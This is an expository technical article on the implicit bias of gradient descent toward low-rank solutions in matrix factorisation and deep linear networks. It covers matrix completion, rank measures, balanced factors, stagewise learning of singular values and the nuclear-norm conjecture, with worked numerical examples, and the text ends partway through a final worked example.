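# Implicit bias of gradient descent toward low-rank solutions: what has been proven for matrix factorisation and linear networks

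## Matrix completion, factorised training and measures of rank

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without a penalty term in the loss (the function that measures misfit). It matters because neural networks usually have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. Many settings of those numbers fit the examples perfectly but predict badly on new data. The settings that training finds, however, often predict well. Researchers have studied the effect in a simpler model, where training adjusts several matrices whose product is the matrix to be learned. Gradient descent often ends at a product of low rank, even though the loss has no term that favours low rank.

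### A table with a missing entry

Suppose two people rate two films. The first person gives the first film a 4 and has not seen the second. The other gives them a 3 and a 5. As a matrix, with x for the missing rating and a semicolon between the rows, the table is

W = [4, x; 3, 5].

Every value of x agrees with the three known ratings, so infinitely many completions fit. In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) give two larger examples of the same problem, a survey with many unanswered questions and Netflix's film ratings, where each user rates only a few titles. They note that nobody can fill such gaps without some further assumption about the matrix.

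The usual assumption is that the matrix has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, so in a rank-one table every row is a multiple of a single row. For the ratings above, this forces 4 · 5 = 3x, so x = 20/3. People who work on recommendation accept the assumption because a few factors seem to account for most of a person's taste. Low rank also reduces the number of unknowns. An n × n matrix of rank r has (2n − r)r degrees of freedom, which for n = 1,000 and r = 10 is 19,900 instead of a million.

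Matrix completion is the task of recovering a matrix from some of its entries. Matrix sensing is the more general task of recovering it from m linear measurements y_i = ⟨A_i, W⟩, where A_i is a known matrix and the bracket means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Completion is the case in which each A_i has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. The standard loss for both is

ℓ(W) = ½ Σ_i (⟨A_i, W⟩ − y_i)².

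With fewer independent measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices bring this loss to zero.

### Rank and its continuous substitutes

Rank is awkward to follow during training because it is always a whole number, so a matrix can be very close to a rank-one matrix and still have rank two. The finer measures are all computed from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 of a matrix W, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A 2×2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes.

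The completion with x = 0 is W = [4, 0; 3, 5]. Then WᵀW = [25, 15; 15, 25], which has eigenvalues 40 and 10. The singular values of W are therefore √40 ≈ 6.32 and √10 ≈ 3.16, and its rank is 2.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, or equivalently of squared singular values, which for this matrix is √50 ≈ 7.07. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 9.49. Both are Schatten norms, (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2 and p = 1 respectively. Below p = 1 the formula satisfies only a weaker triangle inequality, with a constant factor, and is called a quasi-norm. As p shrinks to 0, Σσ^p approaches the number of non-zero singular values. For this matrix the sum is 9.49 at p = 1 and 2.32 at p = 0.1, and its limit is 2. The Schatten-½ quasi-norm is (√6.32 + √3.16)² ≈ 18.43.

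*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced effective rank, defined as exp(H), where H = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the entropy of the proportions p_k, and each p_k is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. In the example, the proportions are 2/3 and 1/3, so H is about 0.637 and the effective rank is about 1.89. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a non-zero constant rescales every norm but leaves the effective rank unchanged, so a matrix can grow in norm while its effective rank falls.

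The same calculations for two other values of x show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Missing entry x | Rank | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Schatten-½ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.32, 3.16 | 7.07 | 9.49 | 18.43 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.54, 1.46 | 7.68 | 9.00 | 15.63 | 1.56 |
| 20/3 | 1 | 9.72, 0 | 9.72 | 9.72 | 9.72 | 1.00 |

Among all completions, x = 0 has the smallest Frobenius norm, x = 3 the smallest nuclear norm, and x = 20/3 the lowest rank and the smallest Schatten-½ value. The nuclear norm result follows because the squared nuclear norm of a 2×2 matrix equals its squared Frobenius norm plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. Here that sum is 50 + x² + 2|20 − 3x|. For x below 20/3 it equals x² − 6x + 90, which is smallest at x = 3.

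A small nuclear norm is therefore not the same as a low rank, and the nuclear norm is popular because it is easier to minimise. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits a set of linear measurements is NP-hard in general, while the nuclear norm is convex (it has no false minima) and standard software can minimise it. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, proved that minimising the nuclear norm gives the same answer as minimising rank when the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, meaning roughly that they nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Observing three entries of a 2×2 table falls far short of that condition.

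### Training the matrix directly

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeated small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a differential equation. With a dot for the derivative in time, it reads Ẇ = −∇ℓ(W) when the entries of W are themselves the trained parameters. For the sensing loss the gradient is

∇ℓ(W) = Σ_i r_i A_i, where r_i = ⟨A_i, W⟩ − y_i is the current error on measurement i.

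Every step is a linear combination of the measurement matrices, so if training starts from W = 0, W always remains such a combination. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) use this in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* to identify the endpoint. Suppose training reaches a zero-loss matrix Ŵ, and let Ŵ + D be any other zero-loss matrix. Both fit the data, so ⟨A_i, D⟩ = 0 for every i. Since Ŵ is a linear combination of the A_i, ⟨Ŵ, D⟩ = 0 as well, and by the Pythagorean theorem ‖Ŵ + D‖² = ‖Ŵ‖² + ‖D‖² in the Frobenius norm. Gradient descent directly on W, starting from zero, therefore finds the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm.

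That answer is useless for matrix completion. The loss does not depend on an unobserved entry, so its derivative with respect to that entry is zero and the entry never changes. In the ratings table, the observed entries rise to 4, 3 and 5 while x stays at 0. If x had started at 7, it would have stayed at 7. When all entries start at zero, the implicit bias is therefore toward filling every gap with zero, which gives the completed table rank 2.

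With plain gradient descent, the preference for low rank comes from the factorised form, but other optimisers can produce it in other ways. *Implicit Bias and Convergence of Matrix Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2026) studies mirror descent, a variant that takes its gradient steps in transformed coordinates. When a Schatten norm with p close to 1 defined the transformation, the method produced low-rank structure in completion experiments without an explicit rank constraint. It also did better than standard methods based on singular value thresholding over the same number of passes, particularly when few entries were available.

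### Training a product of matrices

In a matrix factorisation of depth L one writes

W = W_L W_{L−1} ··· W₁

and runs gradient descent on the factors. W is then the product matrix. The inner dimensions matter a great deal. If a 100 × 100 matrix is the product of a 100 × 5 and a 5 × 100 matrix, its rank cannot exceed 5, and a low-rank result is no surprise. The theory of implicit bias mostly concerns full inner dimensions, each at least as large as the smaller side of W. Every matrix of the right shape is then available (for square factors, let one factor be W and the rest identity matrices), and any tendency to low rank has to come from the training.

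Such a factorisation is a linear network. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear functions, the network computes a single linear map, W_L ··· W₁x = Wx. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) chose linear networks in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* because extra layers add nothing to what the network can express, so any effect of depth must be an effect on optimisation.

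That effect is considerable because the loss is no longer convex as a function of the factors. When all the factors are zero, the gradient is zero, since each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factors. Unless the zero matrix fits the data best, this is a saddle point, a point with zero gradient that is not a minimum, and training near it is slow. Training therefore starts close to zero rather than at it. The initialisation scale α sets how close, but its definition varies between papers. Gunasekar and colleagues multiply the initial product matrix by α, while Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, start each factor at α times the identity, so the product of L factors starts at α^L times the identity. With three layers and α = 0.01, the second convention gives an initial product of 0.000001 times the identity.

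Write G for ∇ℓ(W), the gradient with respect to the product matrix. The chain rule gives gradient flow for each factor:

Ẇ_l = −(W_L ··· W_{l+1})ᵀ G (W_{l−1} ··· W₁)ᵀ,

where an empty product counts as the identity. For two layers the product matrix then moves according to

Ẇ = −W₂W₂ᵀ G − G W₁ᵀW₁,

whereas direct training has Ẇ = −G. In the ratings table G is still zero at the missing entry, but the matrices on either side of G mix its rows and columns. Working out the top-right entry gives

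ẋ = −a(w₂₂ − 5) − b(w₁₁ − 4),

where a is the inner product of the two rows of W₂ and b the inner product of the two columns of W₁. The errors on the neighbouring ratings, one in the same column and one in the same row, now move x. If a and b are positive while those ratings are still too low, x rises with them.

Much of the theory uses a symmetric version, W = UUᵀ with a square U, for matrices that are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that little is lost, because one can place any rectangular matrix as an off-diagonal block inside a larger matrix of this kind. With symmetric measurements, and after dropping a constant factor of 2, the equations are

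U̇ = −GU and Ẇ = −GW − WG.

The second equation no longer contains U, and it shows where a bias toward low rank could come from. If v is a direction in which W is nearly zero, so that Wv ≈ 0, then vᵀẆv = −2vᵀGWv is also nearly zero, however large the error in that direction. W changes quickly in directions where it is already large and barely changes where it is near zero, so a run that starts near zero can fit the data with a few directions before W grows much in the others.

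### The conserved quantity and balanced factors

Gradient flow on a product leaves one quantity fixed for each pair of neighbouring factors. To find it, multiply the equation for Ẇ_{l+1} from the left by W_{l+1}ᵀ, and the equation for Ẇ_l from the right by W_lᵀ. Both right-hand sides become −(W_L ··· W_{l+1})ᵀ G (W_l ··· W₁)ᵀ, so

W_{l+1}ᵀ Ẇ_{l+1} = Ẇ_l W_lᵀ.

Adding the transpose of this equation to itself turns the left side into the time derivative of W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} and the right side into that of W_l W_lᵀ. Hence

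W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ stays constant throughout training.

The derivation assumes nothing about the loss except that it has a gradient. Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived the law for fully linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, then showed that it holds for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinear function between them. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes these constants, one matrix for each hidden layer, as part of a larger family of conservation laws for the same equations.

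An initialisation is balanced if the constant is zero, that is, if W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_l W_lᵀ at every layer. Two examples are setting every factor to α times the identity and using the pair W₂ = U, W₁ = Uᵀ. Under balance, neighbouring factors share their non-zero singular values, and the output directions of one line up with the input directions of the next. The singular values of the factors then multiply, so a singular value of 8 in a three-layer product comes from a singular value of 2 in each factor. This gives an equation for the growth of each singular value of W that involves only W, and most of the analysis of deep factorisations depends on that equation.

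Small random starting weights are nearly, but not exactly, balanced. For example, suppose the factors are single numbers with product w = w₂w₁, the target is 5, and training starts at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0. The law keeps w₁² − w₂² at 0.01, so when the product reaches 5, the squares are about 5.005 and 4.995, and the factors are almost equal. In general, entries of size α in each factor give an imbalance of order α², which stays constant as the factors grow to fit the data. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, use this to justify the idealised assumption of exact balance. They add that the assumption does not restrict what the network can represent, since every matrix is the product of some balanced set of factors.

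Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. In one step of size η, the terms proportional to η cancel, as in the derivation above, but an error proportional to η² remains and can build up. Du and colleagues controlled this error for two factors that approximate a fully known low-rank matrix. They showed that if the step size shrinks with the step count t at least slightly faster than 1/√t, but no faster than 1/t, the imbalance stays small at every step and gradient descent converges to a best fit. For deeper networks, Arora, Cohen and Hazan found in experiments that the equations for balanced gradient flow accurately describe ordinary training with small steps and small starting weights.

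### Reaching zero loss, choosing a solution, and predicting

Results in this area are easy to misread because they concern three separate questions, each with its own proofs: whether training reaches zero loss, which zero-loss matrix it reaches, and whether that matrix predicts the unseen entries.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach zero loss on a non-convex problem. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves fast convergence to a global minimum when the factors start approximately balanced and the product matrix starts with a "deficiency margin", meaning that it already fits better than every matrix whose smallest singular value is at most some fixed δ > 0. In the gradient-flow version that Cohen and Razin present, the loss must also be strongly convex in W, curving upward in every direction. Such a loss has only one minimiser, so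 implicit bias cannot affect which solution is reached. The completion loss is flat along every missing entry, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Most theorems on low-rank bias concern which zero-loss matrix training reaches, and many assume that the loss reaches zero. The best-known conjecture, proposed by Gunasekar and colleagues in 2017, is that gradient flow on UUᵀ from a vanishingly small full-rank start ends at the solution of smallest nuclear norm, provided that the limit exists and fits the data. Arora, Hu and colleagues likewise state that they study the type of solution and set aside whether and how fast training reaches one. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, also separate the two questions, and prove convergence to zero loss only for a special case of the problem they study.

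Good prediction also depends on the data. In matrix completion, the observed entries are the training examples and the unobserved entries are the test set. A bias toward low rank helps if the true matrix has low rank, so 20/3 is the right rating only if the two people's tastes really are proportional. Even if the true matrix has low rank, the observed entries may not determine it. Candès and Recht give the example of a matrix with a single 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. It has rank one, but a random sample of 90 per cent of its entries has a 10 per cent chance of containing only zeros. No method can recover a row with no observed entries.

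For more typical n × n matrices, with singular vectors that point in random directions and rank r at most n^(1/5), Candès and Recht proved that nuclear norm minimisation recovers the matrix exactly, with high probability, from on the order of n^(6/5) r log n randomly placed entries. This guarantee carries over to gradient descent on factors only if training provably ends at the matrix that minimises the nuclear norm.

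## A fully observed matrix: singular values are learned one at a time

Gradient flow on W = UUᵀ has an exact solution when the loss includes every entry of the target W*. Let W* be symmetric with eigenvalues μ₁ > μ₂ > … ≥ 0, which are also its singular values, and let the loss be ½‖W − W*‖² in the Frobenius norm. Only W* has zero loss, so the endpoint is known in advance. W is close to low rank during training because gradient flow fits the large eigenvalues of W* well before the small ones.

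### The equation for each eigenvalue

The gradient is G = W − W*, so the symmetric equation Ẇ = −GW − WG becomes

Ẇ = (W* − W)W + W(W* − W).

Start from U = √α·I. Then W(0) = αI, and α measures the product matrix. In coordinates that make W* diagonal, W(0) is diagonal too, and a diagonal W gives a diagonal right-hand side. W therefore stays diagonal, and its entries σ_i evolve independently:

dσ_i/dt = 2σ_i(μ_i − σ_i).

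This is the logistic equation, familiar as a model of a population that grows up to a ceiling. It implies that the ratio σ_i/(μ_i − σ_i) grows exactly as e^(2μ_i t), and solving for σ_i gives

σ_i(t) = μ_i / (1 + (μ_i/α − 1)e^(−2μ_i t)).

Each σ_i stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at μ_i. It reaches half its final height at

t_i = ln(μ_i/α − 1)/(2μ_i) ≈ (1/2μ_i)·ln(1/α) for small α.

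For μ = (4, 2, 1) and α = 10⁻⁶, the three singular values of W reach half their final values at about t = 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. At t = 2.8, between the first two times, W is close to diag(4, 0.07, 0.0003).

| Time t | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.00005 | 0.000007 | 1.11 |
| 2.8 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 1.93 |
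| 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

Each eigenvalue takes about 2.2/μ_i to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final height, whatever α is. But the gaps between the half-height times grow with ln(1/α), so a smaller α separates the rises more clearly. If W is trained directly instead, Ẇ = W* − W, and from a zero start every eigenvalue follows μ_i(1 − e^(−t)), so all three reach half their height at the same time.

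### Power iteration near zero

While W is tiny, G is approximately −W*, so U̇ = −GU becomes U̇ = W*U. A gradient step of size η then multiplies U by I + ηW*, which stretches the i-th eigendirection by a factor 1 + ημ_i. Repeating this multiplication is power iteration, a classical way to find the leading eigenvector, and the direction with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. In continuous time W(t) ≈ αe^(2tW*), and σ₁/σ₂ grows as e^(2(μ₁ − μ₂)t).

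The second row of the table shows the result. At t = 1 no eigenvalue of W exceeds 0.003, yet the effective rank has already fallen from 3 to 1.11. When σ₁ reaches half its final value, σ₂ is still only about 0.002.

Once σ₁ is close to μ₁, little error remains in the first direction, and the same process continues with the rest of W*. Training is then near a saddle point, since GU = 0 when UUᵀ equals the rank-one part of W* corresponding to μ₁. Training stays near this point until σ₂ is no longer negligible.

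Power iteration does not require a start proportional to the identity, since a small random U also turns toward the leading eigenvectors, but the exact formula requires an aligned start. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same logistic equation for a network with two separate weight matrices. They assumed whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and starting weights that share the target's singular vectors. In their simulations from small random weights, where the directions interact, the learning curves still roughly followed the formula, with some delay.

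Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, made the idea of separate stages precise. With time measured in units of ½ ln(1/α), each curve becomes a step function that jumps at time 1/μ_i as α shrinks to zero. Between jumps, the network computes the best fit of a given rank, and the rank rises by one at each jump. They allowed correlated inputs, provided the input correlations nearly share singular vectors with the input–output correlations, and extended the result to gradient descent with small enough steps.

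### Sharper switches with more layers

With L factors that all start at the same multiple of the identity, each factor contributes σ^(1/L) to an eigenvalue σ of the product. Gradient flow on each factor then gives

dσ/dt = Lσ^(2 − 2/L)(μ − σ),

which is the logistic equation at L = 2. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, derived this law for every depth, with the factor L absorbed into the loss.

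Near zero, an eigenvalue σ of a two-layer product grows exponentially. In a three-layer product it grows at a rate of about 3μσ^(4/3), which is much slower at first but increases with σ. For the same target and the same initial product, 10⁻⁶ times the identity, the half-height times at L = 3 are about 24.9, 49.7 and 99.1. With three layers, σ₁ takes 0.32 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its height, or 1.3 per cent of its half-height time, compared with 0.55 units, or 29 per cent, with two layers. When σ₁ reaches half its height, σ₂ is about 0.000008 with three layers and 0.002 with two.

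Deeper networks can also learn eigenvalues one at a time from a larger initialisation. Gissin and colleagues ask how small the initial product must be for one eigenvalue to be almost fully learned before the next has moved much. As the ratio of the two eigenvalues approaches 1, this threshold shrinks exponentially for two layers but only polynomially for three or more. If the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 1, and the larger must reach 90 per cent of its final value before the smaller passes 10 per cent of its own, solving the equations gives a largest allowed initial value of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ for two layers and 9 × 10⁻⁵ for three. Two-layer training therefore separates eigenvalues of similar size only when the initialisation is too small to be practical.

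### Finite steps and the length of the low-rank phase

Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved corresponding results for ordinary gradient descent at any depth L ≥ 2. Their target is symmetric, and every factor starts at α times the identity, so in their work α measures one factor. If the step size is below

1/((3L − 2)M^(2L − 2)), where M is the larger of α and ‖W*‖^(1/L), with ‖W*‖ the largest absolute eigenvalue,

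the product converges to W* with any negative eigenvalues replaced by zero. For the example with two layers, this allows steps up to 1/16. The loss of negative eigenvalues comes from the identical factors. Starting one factor at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity lets its entry change sign during training, and gradient descent then recovers the whole spectrum.

They count steps by comparing each eigenvalue with its gradient-flow curve. While the eigenvalue's growth is accelerating, gradient descent never runs ahead of the flow and lags behind it by at most a fixed number of steps. This bound is 1,155 steps for the largest eigenvalue in the example, which is loose, and they suspect it is an artefact of the proof.

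Their main theorem gives the periods when W is close to the best rank-r approximation of W*. Each period begins when the r largest eigenvalues have nearly reached their final values and ends when the next one becomes noticeable. In the two-layer example, σ₁ is above 95 per cent of its final value and σ₂ is below 5 per cent of its own from t = 2.27 to t = 2.89. Reducing the initial product from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lengthens this period from 0.62 to 2.35. If two neighbouring eigenvalues of W* are equal, there is no such period between them.

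Chou and colleagues tested the predictions on a 200 × 200 target of rank 3 with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. They measured rank by the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, not by the entropy-based effective rank. This ratio levelled off at 1, then 1.5, then 1.6, which are its values for the best approximations of rank one, two and three. The plateaus occurred where the theorem predicted.

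These low-rank periods are all temporary, because training run to the end reproduces W*, whatever its rank. With a fully observed target, a low-rank result therefore requires either a low-rank target or early stopping. A run can fit all the data at an intermediate rank and stop there on its own only when entries are missing. The theory of greedy low-rank learning addresses this case.

Stopping training early can recover a clear image from noisy data. Chou and colleagues stacked 100 images of the handwritten digit 1 into a matrix, added strong noise and trained products of up to four randomly initialised factors to fit the result. With two factors, a sample image was clear between about 2,000 and 8,000 steps, and with three between about 1,000 and 2,000. After that the noise returned. Training the matrix directly never gave a clean image. Their theorems don't cover rectangular matrices or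 random initialisation, so this is evidence that the effect extends beyond the cases they proved.

### Targets with added noise

Noise changes the learning times by shifting the eigenvalues. If the observed matrix is W* + E with E symmetric, no eigenvalue moves by more than ‖E‖, the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. Suppose W* is a large matrix whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1, and ‖E‖ = 0.2. The second eigenvalue can rise from 2 to at most 2.2, which would move its half-height time from 3.63 to 3.32. Noise also turns some of the zero eigenvalues into small positive ones, but one of size 0.2 reaches half its height only at t ≈ 30.5. For a period before then, W has fitted the signal and little of the noise.

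Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, give bounds for gradient descent in this setting. During the shifted rank-r period, the ratio of nuclear norm to largest singular value differs from that of the clean rank-r approximation by at most 2r‖E‖/μ₁, plus terms that are present even without noise. The error in the rank-r part is also proportional to ‖E‖, but its bound grows as the smallest gap between eigenvalues of W* shrinks. They state in one theorem that gradient descent finally converges to the clean target, but the error bound in that theorem keeps a term proportional to ‖E‖. The actual limit is the noisy matrix with its negative eigenvalues set to zero.

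They also study when a low-rank period exists. For two layers, their conditions require sufficiently large gaps between the leading eigenvalues, a small enough initialisation and a small enough step size. The qualitative conclusion is sound, but the stated thresholds are too lenient because the proof adds a term that it should subtract.

In their own example, the theorem guarantees nothing about the rank-one period. The example has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, factors that start at 0.01 times the identity and a step size of 0.005. Their formulas place the start of the period at about step 415, after its end at about step 172. The period does exist, since the exact gradient-flow solution, with the same accuracy requirements, puts it between about steps 159 and 172, and their simulation shows a plateau for each rank.

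In the same simulation, raising the step size to 0.1 removed the plateaus, which Wang and Chou attribute to the violated conditions. There is also a simpler cause. Near its target, the error in the largest eigenvalue's factor is multiplied by 1 − 2 · 0.1 · 10 = −1 at each step, so it flips sign without shrinking. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the eigenvalue gaps. In other runs with noise, the approximation error grew with the noise level, and training left the rank-two plateau earlier.

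### Training inside a small subspace

The formulas so far rely on starting factors aligned with the target. Yaras, Wang and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Invariant Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Matrix Factorizations*. Each factor can start at any orthogonal matrix times a small scale, which can differ between layers. They proved that if the d × d target has rank r and 2r < d, gradient descent makes essential changes to each factor only within a subspace of dimension 2r. On the other d − 2r directions, the factor keeps its initial singular vectors, and its singular values there are all equal and only shrink.

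The proof uses input directions v for which W*v = 0 and W*ᵀW(0)v = 0, where W(0) is the initial product. Each equation imposes at most r linear conditions, so at least d − 2r independent directions satisfy both. Along these directions, the target drops out of the gradient, and each update only rescales the factors. For a 30 × 30 target of rank 3, at least 24 directions in each factor never rotate.

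This allows a much smaller factorisation to approximate the full one. For d = 1,000, r = 5 and three layers that start at scale 0.001, the smaller factorisation has 300 trained numbers instead of three million, and the squared difference between the two products stays below 10⁻¹⁵ throughout training. In matrix completion, the same compression failed until Yaras and colleagues also trained the outer matrices slowly. With 20 per cent of the entries observed, this modified version converged about five times faster than the full factorisation, but the theorem does not cover that case.

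In a longer preprint, *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Yaras, Wang and colleagues prove that the same structure holds for linear networks with whitened inputs. They present this as direct evidence that gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions. But any method that reaches zero loss on a fully observed target of rank r ends at rank r. The proof adds that, when training starts from small weights, the product stays close to a matrix of rank at most 2r at every step.

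## Commuting measurements: convergence to the smallest nuclear norm

With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many matrices have zero loss, and gradient descent has to end at one of them. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that it ends at the one with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair.

### The experiments behind the conjecture

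Gunasekar and colleagues planted a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 with no negative eigenvalues, took 300 random measurements of it, and ran gradient descent on W = UUᵀ. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, so 300 measurements leave most of it undetermined. They varied the number of columns in U, which limits the rank of W. With fewer than about six columns, this limit can explain a good recovery. With all 50 columns, the rank is unrestricted, yet gradient descent still recovered the planted matrix well, provided it started close to zero and took small steps.

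Training W directly also reached zero loss, but its solution was far from the planted matrix. Factorised training that started from a decomposition of this solution also ended far from the planted matrix. Recovery therefore depends on the starting point as well as the factorised form.

In another experiment they took only 25 measurements, too few to determine a matrix of rank 2, so recovery was impossible. Gradient descent still reached solutions with a low nuclear norm. They therefore describe the bias in terms of the nuclear norm and treat recovery of the planted matrix as a separate question.

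They also ran tests on real data, the MovieLens set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They held out ten ratings per user for testing and fitted the rest almost exactly, using two factors with the full inner dimension of 943.

| Method | Test error | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 0.288 | 8,391 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 0.263 | 8,876 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 1.000 | 20,912 |

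Factorised training came within 6 per cent of the smallest nuclear norm, while direct training ended at about two and a half times that value. The factorised solution also predicted the held-out ratings slightly better than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, though Gunasekar and colleagues put little weight on the test errors. They call the run a coarse approximation of gradient flow, so the 6 per cent gap is weak evidence for or against convergence to the smallest nuclear norm.

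Their last test was an exhaustive search over small completion problems. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six distinct entries, so there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each pattern, they tried ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 for every observed entry, which gives 10⁴ problems per pattern and 150,000 in all. They discarded the problems with no positive semidefinite completion and solved the gradient-flow equation numerically for the rest. When U started with a Frobenius norm of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, most runs ended very close to the smallest nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the largest deviation. The match was worse when U started with norm 1.

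### The exact statement

Let W_∞(W(0)) be the matrix that gradient flow on UUᵀ reaches from W(0) after infinite time. The conjecture concerns starts of the form αW_init, where W_init is any fixed matrix of full rank, so α measures the product matrix. It reads: if the limit

Ŵ = lim_{α→0} W_∞(αW_init)

exists and has zero loss, then Ŵ has the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the data and have no negative eigenvalues.

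The order of the limits matters. Time goes to infinity with α fixed, and then α shrinks. The full-rank requirement rules out factors with a restricted inner dimension.

In some of the larger experiments, Gunasekar and colleagues saw a visible gap between the nuclear norm they reached and the minimum. They suggested that their initialisations might still be too large, that the numerical approximation might be at fault, or that the conjecture might need weakening. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) later refuted the conjecture with counterexamples, which do not affect the theorem for commuting measurements.

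### The proof when the measurements commute

The theorem assumes symmetric matrices A_i that commute, and a start at αI. The proof first solves the flow exactly. Let s_i(t) be minus the integral of the error r_i from time 0 to t, and let

S(t) = Σ_i s_i(t)A_i.

Then Ṡ = −Σ r_iA_i = −G. All the A_i commute, so S commutes with its own derivative, and the ordinary rule for differentiating an exponential applies: the derivative of exp(S) is Ṡ exp(S). It follows that

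W(t) = exp(S(t)) W(0) exp(S(t))

solves the equation Ẇ = −GW − WG. The whole state of training is now contained in the m numbers s_i.

Commuting symmetric matrices have a common basis of perpendicular eigenvectors v_k. S is diagonal in that basis at every time, and so is the start αI. W therefore keeps the eigenvectors v_k throughout training, and only its eigenvalues change:

λ_k(t) = α exp(2S_k(t)),

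where S_k is the eigenvalue of S that belongs to v_k.

Next comes a test for the smallest nuclear norm. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm is just the trace. Suppose there are weights ν_i for which the matrix N = Σ ν_iA_i has no eigenvalue above 1, and has eigenvalue exactly 1 on each v_k where Ŵ is nonzero. Take any other matrix V that fits the data and has no negative eigenvalues. Then

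tr V ≥ ⟨N, V⟩ = Σ ν_i y_i = ⟨N, Ŵ⟩ = tr Ŵ.

The inequality holds because N has no eigenvalue above 1. The two equalities in the middle hold because V and Ŵ both fit the data, and the last equality holds because N acts as the identity wherever Ŵ is nonzero. So no V has a smaller trace than Ŵ. The conditions used here on N and Ŵ are the KKT optimality conditions of the nuclear norm problem.

It remains to find the weights, and training supplies them. Set β = ½ ln(1/α) and ν_i = s_i/β, with s_i taken at the end of training. If n_k is the eigenvalue of N on v_k, the formula for λ_k becomes

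λ_k = exp(2β(n_k − 1)), or n_k = 1 + ln λ_k/(2β).

As α shrinks to zero, β grows without bound. If λ_k tends to a positive number, the fraction tends to zero and n_k tends to 1. If λ_k tends to zero, its logarithm is eventually negative, so n_k is below 1. Both conditions hold in the limit, so Ŵ has the smallest nuclear norm.

Because each eigenvalue depends exponentially on S_k, one that starts at α can reach a fixed positive size only if S_k grows to about ½ ln(1/α). S_k must reach this same threshold in every direction whose eigenvalue does not vanish as α → 0, and must stay below it in all others.

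The argument never uses the fact that r_i is the current error, so any signals r_i(t) that bring the loss to zero would lead to the same conclusion. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that the result also covers stochastic training, where each step uses only some of the measurements, if the steps are infinitely small. A finite step of size η multiplies U by I − ηG, while the exact flow would multiply it by an exponential, so W drifts away from the set of matrices of the form α exp(2S). Momentum causes a similar drift. Training W directly avoids this drift, because any combination of gradients stays in the linear space that the A_i span.

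The theorem assumes that gradient flow converges to a solution that fits the data. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that the flow converges when the measurements commute, so convergence no longer has to be assumed.

### One measurement, worked out

Take a single measurement, A = diag(2, 1) with y = 2, and start from W(0) = 10⁻⁴·I. A matrix W fits the data if 2w₁₁ + w₂₂ = 2. With one measurement there is one number s, and

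W = 10⁻⁴ · diag(e^(4s), e^(2s)).

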